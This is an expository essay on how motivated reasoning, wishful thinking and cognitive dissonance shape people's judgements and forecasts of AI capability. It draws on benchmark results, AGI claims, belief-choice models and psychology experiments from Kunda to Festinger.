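# Cognitive dissonance and wishful thinking in judgements about AI capability

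## What would it mean for a judgement about AI to be shaped by hope or commitment?

A capability judgement is a claim about what an AI system can do now, or a forecast of what such systems will do by some date. Engineers, investors, ministers and patients all make such judgements, and many of them would prefer one answer to another. That preference may lead to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which a person searches for, weighs or recalls evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. People mostly do not notice they are doing this, and it can lead them to underrate a machine as easily as to overrate it. Psychologists developed the idea by studying other subjects, such as coffee, capital punishment and people's opinions of themselves, so applying it to AI takes some care.

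### One exam, two readings

In November 2026 a team mostly from Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The tasks are ones that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team gave 18 models 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model got every variant right on every repeat.

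Suppose two researchers read those figures. Mira leads a team at a company that sells AI agents and holds a good deal of its stock. Tomas has spent fifteen years on a rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning, and has said in print that language models will never be dependable. Mira concludes that the ability is plainly there and the rest is engineering. Tomas concludes that a system which trips on about one in seven families of trivial tasks never had the ability in the first place. (Mira and Tomas are invented. The figures are real.)

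Neither researcher has misread anything. Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's "ceiling", what it can do at least once, from its "floor", what it does every time, and each researcher has focused on one of these. Mira could also point out that the exam's makers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in testing and a failure would look absurd to people. Tomas could answer that the makers drew their categories from real failures that users posted online.

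Each researcher probably has both a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and an accuracy motive, the wish to reach the true one. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats these as separate quantities, so both can be strong in the same person. Mira may badly want to know whether agents are dependable, because her customers will find out, and also badly want the answer to be yes. Researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional motive outweighs the accuracy motive.

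Wishful thinking, or desirability bias, is narrower. It means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it, or a lower one because one dreads it. If Mira puts 90% on dependable agents within two years, but would have said 70% without the stock, the difference is wishful thinking. Experimenters have been trying to produce such differences in the laboratory since the 1950s.

Cognitive dissonance is discomfort at holding inconsistent beliefs, or at having acted against a belief, and people may relieve it by changing what they believe. Tomas is the one at risk of it here, because he has published the word "never". If next year's models score 99.9% on every repeat, the result will conflict with his claim, and the easiest belief to change may be his opinion of what the exam measures. Psychologists require discomfort, but everyday use of the term is looser. The machine-learning pioneer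 Yoshua Bengio told TIME that humans are "very good at cognitive dissonance", meaning that they hold inconsistent views when it helps them reach goals or save face.

Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. If Tomas owned shares in Mira's company, he would lose money by being right, but he could still read each failure as typical and each success as a fluke. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people who rated the logic of texts. Those who believed that AI cannot think tended to overrate human writing, and those who believed it can tended to overrate the AI's. The raters were divided by what they believed about AI, which need not match what they hoped.

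### Kunda's account: a wish needs an excuse

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). On this account, someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to construct a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The person searches memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, combines them, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds up. People therefore believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". The search is biased, but it feels like ordinary thinking, and the person does not see that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

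Several of the experiments in Kunda's review show that motivation biases people's judgements, but only within limits. In one, experimenters led introverts and extraverts to believe that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups shifted their view of themselves towards whichever trait they believed was useful, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In another, people read a study linking caffeine to disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the methods from the weaker. They were biased even though they were reading closely, which is a reason to doubt that expertise and attention prevent bias.

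People tend to rate themselves above average, and Kunda reports that they do so more on ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, where each person can pick the definition that suits them. The tendency shrinks when they are given a specific definition. This is the finding that matters most for AI, because wishes can influence a judgement more when its terms are vague.

Kunda called the case for this account "by no means ironclad", since nobody can observe a memory search and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Critics in the 1970s had also argued that people who seem to believe what they want may simply have started from different beliefs. Kunda replied that some results are hard to explain this way, especially those of dissonance experiments, where people stop changing their attitudes if a tranquilliser has reduced their arousal. Her reply works for the field as a whole but doesn't settle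 any single case, and Tomas and Mira certainly started from different beliefs.

### Why AI leaves so much room

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists had reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both men's companies gain if people accept the claim, but that does not show why the two men made it.

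Two people can accept all the same measurements of an AI system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the term has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists, among others, a system that does "most economically valuable work" at human level or better, one that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and a scoring scheme on which OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 reaches 27% and GPT-5 57%. It concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come is about which definition people mean. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed point of comparison, because humans differ enormously in schooling, skills and tools. When a research team said in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in a model, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done. According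 to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), they disagreed about whether it counted.

Measurements of AI capability also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester spends on prompts, tools and settings to bring out a system's best performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goals for itself. The AGI Society gives GPT-6 Astra's score on it as 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who wants the low figure can argue that a fair test treats every model alike, while someone who wants the high one can argue that a test should run a model the way its makers intended. Both arguments are decent enough to support motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it.

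Much smaller changes matter as well. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy questions, presenting each question in 32 ways that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. For every model, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty under a single set-up was at most 0.65, where 1 would mean the same questions came out hard each time. A list of things a model "cannot do" based on one set of prompts therefore partly reflects how those prompts happened to be written.

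Models' abilities are also uneven, which the economist Joshua Gans calls "artificial jagged intelligence". As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises his model, a system can be excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly. *HumanVQA* (2026) shows this unevenness in questions about images. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of human participants answered correctly, all eleven strong models solved 261. At least one model got each of the others wrong, though only two questions were missed by nine or more models. All eleven models also correctly answered 18 questions that at least half of the people got wrong. Someone who wants an example of machine stupidity, or of machine superiority, can therefore easily find a real one.

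Hope or commitment can shape how people interpret even a test with an answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 specialist questions, and its makers threw out any question that a leading model could answer at the time, so low early scores were partly built in (University of Sydney, 2026). When Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, the headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* raised "the first signs of AGI", although experts in the summary below it said it was no such thing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) adds that 16 of 99 physics questions its researchers checked closely had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. An enthusiast can use these errors to excuse a poor score, while a sceptic can use them to ask how a model came to "know" a wrong answer.

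Claims about AI capability also go out of date quickly. The web page for SimpleBench, a test of trick questions and everyday reasoning, had a heading that said human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models. Its makers have since struck through those two words, along with a sentence saying that people, at 83.7%, beat every model tested. The human score is based on nine participants. Anyone who read the page before the correction may still hold an outdated belief that came from a respectable source.

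### Errors that need no wish

People can misjudge AI without wishing for a particular answer, and some of the most common errors of this kind would look just like motivated ones to an outsider.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but a person who sees the first doubling and adds the same amount each year expects it to be six times as large. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes what looks like the same error in AI research. He writes that most research went ahead as if the available computing power were constant, although it grew massively over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Researchers could assume this without wanting it to be true, because computing power is more or less constant within a project's budget and deadline.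 People can make the opposite mistake just as innocently, by extending a growth curve past the point where it flattens.

Anthropomorphism, reading a machine as if it were a person, can also make people overrate or underrate it. Fluent prose from a human is good evidence of understanding, so people credit a fluent chatbot with understanding too. A human who could not count coffee mugs would be unfit for most work, so a model that miscounts them looks unfit for everything. The "shock value" that Kelly and colleagues required of their prompts depends on this habit, because the failures are shocking only if we expect hard skills to come with easy ones, as they do in people.

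Anchoring is the pull of a starting point on a later estimate, and with AI the starting point is often an old system. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls thinking that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" when the systems in his own laboratory were far worse than a human. Within months of ChatGPT's release, he had revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He may have reasonably based the old estimate on weak systems and then kept it slightly too long.

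Bengio's commitment to his field may also have shaped his judgement of ChatGPT. He writes that his immediate reaction was "to look for its failures", and that he found some in the kind of deliberate reasoning that his own research programme was trying to add to neural networks. In the same essay, he says that accepting the dangers of AI was hard because his career and his sense of his own worth were tied to the field. He does not say that this is why he looked for failures, and a good scientist would look for them anyway.

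Kunda's review suggests why hope and expectation are so hard to separate. People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer. In one experiment, participants read about a stranger and some days later judged whether the stranger suited a job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and more introverted behaviour if it called for an introvert. Kunda thought a motive might only affect which question people ask. Mira would ask whether the model can do the task, Tomas would ask whether it still fails, and each would recall cases that fit the question, as people without a stake also do. If Kunda was right, a hope and an expectation can lead to exactly the same argument.

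### Who might want what

The table below lists motives that members of six groups might have. Motives are easy to propose, and these are hypotheses about what people might want, not findings about what they believe. "Up" means a push towards overestimating what AI can do, and "down" means a push towards underestimating it.

| Group | What they might want to be true | Push | What might push them the other way |
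|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | Their product is powerful and their shares will rise | Up | Wanting the product to fall short of anything dangerous, or of a level that brings regulation (down) |
| Investors | The companies they hold will grow | Up | Having stayed out of the boom, or bet against it (down) |
| Academics in rival paradigms | The dominant method is missing what their own method supplies | Down | Money and prestige that reach the whole field when AI looks strong (up) |
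| AI safety researchers | The problem they gave their careers to is real and urgent | Up | Dread of the outcome, and a wish for more time (down) |
| Professionals whose work AI threatens | Their skill stays out of a machine's reach | Down | Wanting the public to take the threat seriously enough to protect them (up) |
| Hopeful users, such as patients awaiting a cure | Help will arrive soon | Up | Wanting human company or their own skills to keep their value (down) |

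For some of these cases, we have at least an observer's account of the motives. Sutton says the computer-chess researchers who had built human knowledge into their programs "wanted methods based on human input to win". He works in machine learning, the side that came out ahead, so his description comes from one party to the dispute. In AI safety, *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, by Meindertsma and Ivanov, discusses psychological reasons for ignoring the risks as well as for being a "doomer". One of the two founded a group that campaigns to pause AI development.

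The last column makes the table a poor tool for prediction. If an AI company's employee says that the models are astonishing, we can attribute that to their shares, and if the same employee says that the models are nothing to fear, we can attribute that to a wish to avoid regulation. Because the employee's interests could explain either answer, they give us no reason to expect one over the other. Humanity's First Exam is a small example. Google DeepMind had an obvious stake in how its own models did, but *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a competitor's model came top with 92.4%. If a Google model had won, many readers would have thought the stake explained the result.

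Hutmacher and colleagues think the most promising guide to which motive is stronger is how central a belief is to a person's identity. On that view, Tomas's fifteen years should influence his judgement more than Mira's stock influences hers, unless building AI is as central to her identity as criticising it is to his. But Hutmacher and colleagues also say this guide needs more testing, and point to simple learning tasks in which a similar bias appears even though no one's identity is at stake.

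The disagreement between Mira and Tomas may also be a selection effect. He may have joined the rival programme because he already doubted language models, and she may have joined the company because she already believed in them. They would then disagree as they do now even if hope and commitment had no influence on their judgements. Kunda's remedy in the laboratory is to hold the wish fixed and reverse the evidence. Here that would mean giving both of them the same two figures, 98% on one try and 85.8% on every try, for a system of the kind Tomas builds, and seeing which figure each quotes.

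## How does wanting an outcome change the probability a person gives it?

Mira and Tomas differ in what they believe as well as in what they want, so we can't tell from their forecasts how much wanting an outcome affected them. In a laboratory, experimenters can show everyone the same evidence and randomly assign which outcome each person has reason to want. If the groups then give different forecasts on average, the difference in what they want is the obvious explanation. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments of this kind, mostly on subjects other than AI, and the results are more mixed than one might expect. A simple economic model helps show what size and shape of bias to look for in those results.

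### Trading comfort against plausibility

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, start from the idea that what people expect to happen affects how they feel now. A patient who expects to recover feels better today than one who expects to die, whatever happens later. Everyone therefore has some reason to believe in the more pleasant outcome. Evidence limits how far they can shift their beliefs, because a belief gets harder to justify the further it moves from what a neutral expert would think.

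Suppose the evidence gives each outcome i a probability pᵢ, the outcome would be worth uᵢ to the person, and the person ends up believing a probability qᵢ. In the model, people choose the q's that make this expression as large as possible:

Σ qᵢuᵢ − c Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first sum is how good the future looks to someone with beliefs q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, which is zero if q and p are the same. The number c is the penalty for each unit of divergence. Caplin and Leahy don't specify whether people change their beliefs through selective memory, selective attention or some other route, so "choose" need not mean a conscious choice.

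The probabilities have to add up to one, so a person can only raise one by lowering another. At the best choice, moving a sliver of probability between two outcomes no longer helps, which means that uᵢ − c ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − c has the same value for every outcome. Rearranging gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(uᵢ/c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With only two outcomes, one good and one bad, dividing one equation by the other gives

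ln(q_bad/q_good) = ln(p_bad/p_good) − (u_good − u_bad)/c

The odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The last equation means that a wish shifts a person's log-odds by the same amount whatever probability the evidence supports. That amount depends on how much the person has at stake and how hard it is to distort the belief.

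Take a translator who dreads losing her job to AI, and suppose that the evidence gives this a 40% chance. If dread shifts her log-odds by −0.7, it roughly halves her odds, from 0.67 to 0.33, and she believes the chance is about 25%. The same shift has very different effects elsewhere on the scale:

| Chance of losing the job, on the evidence | What she believes | Difference in percentage points |
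|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 |
| 40% | 25% | 15 |
| 59% | 42% | 17 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 98% | 96% | 2 |

The difference is greatest when the bad outcome is slightly more likely than the good one. If a neutral observer gives the translator a 59% chance of losing her job, she thinks she will probably keep it. Wanting an outcome has little effect on probabilities near 0% or 100%, and no effect on a probability of zero.

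The exact pattern depends on how the model measures the divergence between belief and evidence. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared distance instead, so a wish moves a belief by the same number of percentage points at 10% as at 40%. Both models allow more bias when the evidence is unclear, which is a separate matter from whether the probability is near 50%. Caplin and Leahy point out that there may be little room for wishful thinking about a coin that everyone knows to be fair, even though its chance of landing heads is 50%. Forecasts about AI often combine a middling probability with evidence that people can read in several ways, and the model allows a wish to shift a belief most under those conditions.

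Caplin and Leahy also give an example in which the bias changes what someone does. Doing a chore today lowers a person's utility by 1. Doing it later lowers it by 0.5 if the person is free then and by 2 if they are busy, and the two are equally likely. Waiting therefore lowers utility by 1.25 on average, so the person should act now. With c set to 1, a wishful thinker puts the chance of being free at 82%, expects waiting to lower utility by only 0.77, and waits. If "free" becomes "the project goes quickly", the same calculation explains why people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

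In a second version of the model, people distort their interpretation of each new piece of evidence, then combine it with their earlier beliefs by the correct rule of probability, so their reasoning seems sound to them. Two such people who start with very different beliefs can disagree even more after seeing the same evidence, so Mira and Tomas could both become more confident after the same exam.

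### Farmers and bakers

In an experiment at Oxford, Mayraz (2011, *Wishful Thinking*) tested whether having a stake in an outcome is enough to change a person's forecast of it. The 145 students saw charts of wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and predicted the price at a later date. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who would sell wheat at that later price and so gained if it was high. In the other sessions they were "bakers", who would have to buy wheat and so gained if it was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

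Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale that ran from £4,000 to £16,000. This leaves out 13 students who admitted to shading their answers; including them reduces the gap to £390. The gap was £635 on the charts where students were least confident and £269 on the rest, which fits the idea that wishes affect predictions more when the evidence is unclear.

Mayraz found a larger bias among students who were more confident in their predictions, with a gap of £628 compared with £276 among the less confident, although that comparison is statistically weak. This suggests that the students weren't simply writing down a number they liked because they thought the task was hopeless, since the bias should then have been strongest among those with little confidence.

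Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version of the experiment online with 181 people and found the opposite of the original result, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. Compared with a third group who had no stake, farmers predicted lower prices and bakers predicted higher ones, so both groups looked pessimistic. Only the farmers who were relatively comfortable with risk were optimistic.

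Many of these people may have been hedging. A farmer who predicts a low price wins the accuracy bonus only when the wheat sells badly, so the prediction works as a small insurance policy. Mayraz had also worried about this, since hedging would hide wishful thinking and could even reverse it. Hedging would also explain why people who like risk behaved differently. A paid prediction may therefore not be what the person believes, which makes both experiments harder to interpret.

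### "Will it happen?" and "How likely is it?"

Many of the older experiments used a deck of cards. The experimenter told people how many cards were marked, made drawing a marked card either welcome or unwelcome, and asked what they expected to draw. In 2007, Krizan and Windschitl reviewed the pooled results of experiments on wishful thinking. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the review found that wishes affected people's predictions of what would happen, but found no such effect on the probabilities they stated or on their confidence.

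That difference might have been specific to card games, where people already know the odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested for it with basketball in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin flip, promised them a candy bar if that team won, and showed them about six minutes of a real game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point.

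Some of the students then had to say which team would win, and 75% named their own. Others had to say which team was *more likely* to win, and only 49% named their own. The two questions offered the same two answers and are logically equivalent. Nearly all the difference came from students with the white team, which was behind. Of these, 74% predicted that their team would win, but only 31% said that it was more likely to.

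Park and colleagues found a similar difference with an obstacle race. Among people with a stake in the runner in second place, 82% predicted he would win, while 44% said he was more likely to win. Some bias remained in this study even with the probability question, since 68% of those who answered it favoured their own runner, and about half would have done so by chance.

Park and colleagues favour the explanation that people hear "who will win?" as an invitation to give a hunch, or perhaps to show support, and "who is more likely to win?" as a request to assess the evidence. When they asked 101 people directly, the respondents found the first question slightly more like a request for a hunch. They also cite a study of oil exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance.

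Public statements about AI such as "machines will do this by 2030" and "machines will never do this" are predictions in Park and colleagues' sense. A person who makes one may give a much more cautious answer when asked for a probability, and that probability is the better guide to what the person thinks the evidence shows.

### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found so little wishful thinking because they mostly offered people prizes, and dread might have a stronger effect than hope. In five experiments with 1,714 people, they gave participants a reason to fear one answer to a simple question about what was in front of them.

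In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and on others a right tilt did. Their answers did not affect the shock, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% of the time when it could bring a shock. For the hardest patterns the gap was about eight percentage points. Participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty, and their confidence was biased about as much as their answers. Wishes can therefore affect stated probabilities too, at least when people are anxious.

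In three online experiments where the threat was losing money, the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 points. Across all four experiments, people identified safe patterns correctly 78.1% of the time and threatening ones 69.8% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues warn against assuming the gaps would be the same size in other settings, because they vary so much even between similar tasks.

The fifth experiment compared dread with hope directly. Half of its 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared. The rest started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one appeared. The two groups could expect to earn the same amount. The first group showed a wishful bias of about 14 points, and the second showed a pessimistic bias of about 5 points. Hedging may explain the pessimism here too, because the pessimism was small and statistically insignificant among participants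 who said they liked risk.

Under the belief-choice model, bigger stakes should shift beliefs more, but some results fit this prediction poorly. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety but did not become significantly more biased. Mayraz found about half the bias when he halved the stakes, but with too few people to rule out chance. The experiments give much stronger support to the model's claim that wishes affect beliefs more when the evidence is unclear.

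The bias also varied a good deal between people. Participants who showed it in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half (the correlation was around 0.5), and some consistently leaned towards the answer they feared.

### Does it help to pay people for being right?

If people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce the bias. Mayraz tested this by varying the maximum bonus for accuracy. Under the best-known model of this type, by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the bias to a fifth of its size. The gap between farmers and bakers was £298 with a £1 bonus, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fall that large.

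Massey, Simmons and Armor collected predictions from American football fans every week of the 2008 season and found that the fans were still too optimistic about their favourite teams when it ended. In a later study by Simmons and Massey, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, rewards of up to $50 for accuracy did not correct fans' optimism either.

Engelmann and colleagues offered bonuses up to 200 times as large as their smallest ones. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but did not make them more accurate or less biased. Extra effort doesn't help when people are judging a pattern that flashes up and vanishes.

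In their fourth experiment, participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to say which colour was in the majority, so they could count. Just over half never counted, and a bigger bonus did not reduce their bias. It did reduce bias among those who sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. The bigger bonus seems to have helped only where it led people to get better evidence.

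Huseynov and colleagues found something similar with cattle producers who predicted the sale prices of bulls from videos. The producers were too optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also received measurements of the animals. A reward for accurate AI forecasts may do little to reduce bias if the person just thinks harder about the same headlines. It is more likely to help if it gets them to run a test or look up how earlier forecasts turned out.

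### Professionals and markets

There is some sign of wishful thinking even among professionals, who know more than students do about the things they forecast and make similar forecasts repeatedly. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1990 survey in which Japanese exporters tended to expect the yen to weaken and importers tended to expect it to strengthen, which in each case was the change that would help them. But the firms' interests were not assigned at random, so exporters and importers may have differed in other ways.

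Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, found that stock analysts reacted too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings per share and too much when forecasting its capital spending. A model much like Caplin and Leahy's can produce both errors if it penalises distorting one kind of belief more than the other. The model also predicts more overreaction in longer-term forecasts. Wishful thinking could therefore explain the pattern, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes what the analysts want.

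In two laboratory experiments, Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, found that trading made wishful thinking worse, although wishful thinkers might be expected to drop out of a market as they lost money. People bet more heavily on outcomes they wanted, and other traders took the heavy bets as a sign that the bettors knew something. Forsythe (1999) reports a milder result from a laboratory market modelled on election betting. Traders leaned towards the outcomes they preferred, but on average relative prices stayed close to what they should have been.

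Caplin and Leahy apply their model to investment in a new and uncertain technology and argue that wishful thinkers would bid its price above what objective investors would pay. If they are right, a high share price for an AI company is evidence about both its prospects and its shareholders' hopes.

### Good news and bad news

Researchers have also studied whether people learn more from good news than from bad. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their answers more when the figure was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Sharot took this to mean that people discount bad news, which would allow optimism to persist despite evidence against it.

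Critics, including Shah and colleagues in 2016 and Burton and colleagues in 2022, replied that people with no bias could produce the same pattern. For example, a non-smoker might put her own risk of a lung disease at 5% and the average person's at 20%, then learn that the average is 10%. This is good news, since the disease is half as common as she thought, and she should lower her estimate of her own risk. But 10% is higher than her 5%, so the experimenters count it as bad news and count her as failing to learn from it. People often put their own risk below average, sometimes for good reasons, so mistakes like this accumulate in the cases labelled bad news. Burton and colleagues also found the lopsided pattern with neutral events, where there is nothing to be optimistic about.

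Engelmann and colleagues add that Sharot's studies did not vary what people wanted. Later experiments have used tasks where the correct response to each piece of news is known. Their review describes a 2021 experiment by Barron that found no difference in how readily people took in good and bad news about winning money. Experiments that gave people news about their own abilities have had mixed results. It is therefore too early to assume that AI enthusiasts or sceptics take in welcome news more readily than unwelcome news just because people in general do.

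### When fear raises the probability

Dread can also make a bad outcome seem more likely. Mayraz's own model has the same exponential form as Caplin and Leahy's, with a number for each person that can be positive or negative. For someone with a negative number, the translator's shift of −0.7 becomes +0.7, and evidence that supports 40% leads to a belief of about 57%. Two equally frightened translators could therefore read the same evidence and reach probabilities of about 25% and 57%.

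People may lean towards the worse outcome to avoid disappointment. Someone who expects to lose a job, for example, may find the loss easier to bear. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism, and Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire. People who scored higher tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

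Another reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Park and colleagues point to experiments in which people become pessimistic when underestimating a danger would be more harmful than overestimating it. The participants who waited for Engelmann's shocks could do nothing to prevent them, so a false sense of safety did them little harm beyond a missed bonus. But when an engineer decides whether an AI system is safe to release, a missed danger may hurt people, while a false alarm may only cause a delay.

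The engineer can sensibly act with more caution than the probability alone seems to call for, but that caution belongs in the decision. If the engineer adds it to the probability and reports 57% where the evidence supports 40%, a manager who then adds a safety margin will count the same caution twice.

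## How does a past commitment change what a person believes later?

The students in the wheat-price experiments had a reason to want a price to rise or fall, but they had never told anyone that it would. People who judge AI have often published a forecast, built a career on one method or promised customers that a product will work, and new evidence can make any of these look like a mistake. The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the best-known account of how people respond, the theory of cognitive dissonance, in a 1957 book. Some of the evidence that made the theory famous has since been discredited. Better evidence supports the simpler claim that arguing for a position makes people believe it a little more, even when someone else chose the position.

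### A published "never"

Tomas, the invented critic of language models, has said in print that they will never be dependable. Suppose he added that no language model would ever get a perfect score on Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind team's 2026 test of tasks that people find easy. Suppose also that a language model gets a perfect score a year later.

Tomas has made a commitment, and he now faces a fact that conflicts with it. He thinks of himself as someone who knows the field, yet he said this could not happen. In Festinger's theory the conflict is uncomfortable, and people try to get rid of the discomfort much as hungry people look for food. Tomas can't unpublish his sentence or make the model fail. He can change what he believes, though, and there are several ways to do it:

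- He can change the belief, and accept that language models can be dependable.
- He can discount the fact. Perhaps the exam questions had leaked into the model's training data.
- He can redefine the terms. By "dependable" he meant dependable in a hospital or a power station, and counting coffee mugs is no test of that.
- He can add supporting beliefs. The model costs too much for anyone to use, say, and its makers probably got there by borrowing ideas from his own field.

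Tomas may be right to make any of these arguments. Exam questions do leak, and passing an exam is not the same as running a power station. Festinger claims only that the discomfort gives Tomas a reason to look for such arguments, and that he will tend to change whichever belief is easiest to change. Because he has spent fifteen years on a rival approach, that is unlikely to be his belief about language models.

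Mira is in the same position if she promised her customers dependable agents by this year and the agents still make mistakes. She can blame how customers set them up, or say that she always meant dependable with a person checking the work.

Festinger also proposed a rough measure of how strong the dissonance is. Give each of Tomas's relevant beliefs a weight for how much it matters to him. Let D be the total weight of the beliefs that conflict with his claim, and C the total weight of those that support it. Then

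dissonance = D / (D + C)

If D is 6 and C is 4, the dissonance is 0.6. If Tomas decides that the exam hardly matters, so that D falls to 2, the dissonance drops to 0.33. If he leaves D alone but finds new supporting beliefs with a total weight of 5, it drops to 0.4. Either way he feels better and keeps his "never". Nobody can measure these weights, which is a real weakness, because a psychologist can say afterwards that whatever Tomas did was the easiest way to reduce the dissonance.

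### The flood that did not come

Festinger thought he had seen past commitment affect a whole group's beliefs. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists reported that the followers kept their faith when nothing happened. By their account, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had called off the flood, and people who had previously avoided publicity sought converts.

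In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compares this account with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the period. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, Martin's leading follower, sent out an announcement in August. The book says that apparently nobody published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to arrive. Martin told a magazine editor that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled never defend the prediction.

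The observers also helped to produce what they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, he told Laughead that his faith was wavering and asked for reassurance. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Festinger would expect a committed believer to say this, but Riecken had prompted it. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin started writing the message that explained the failure.

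Kelly has stronger evidence about what the group did before the flood date, and how much the researchers interfered, than about what people believed afterwards. He found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. He infers that they dropped the prophecy because he sees no sign that they promoted it. He accepts that the group held on to the new message for a few days, and both Laugheads and Martin went on believing in messages from aliens. But other researchers who studied groups whose prophecies failed, including a Pentecostal group in 1962 and a Baha'i group in 1983, didn't find the surge of recruitment that Festinger described either.

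*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, relied on the book in an essay on group beliefs. The story of Martin's followers is not good enough evidence that AI forecasters will promote their beliefs harder after a predicted date passes without the event.

### Lying for a dollar

Festinger's theory also rests on laboratory work. In his most famous experiment, published with James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.8 points higher than students who had told no lie, while those paid $20 rated them only 0.4 points higher. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to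 lie, but students paid $1 had no such excuse and could ease their discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

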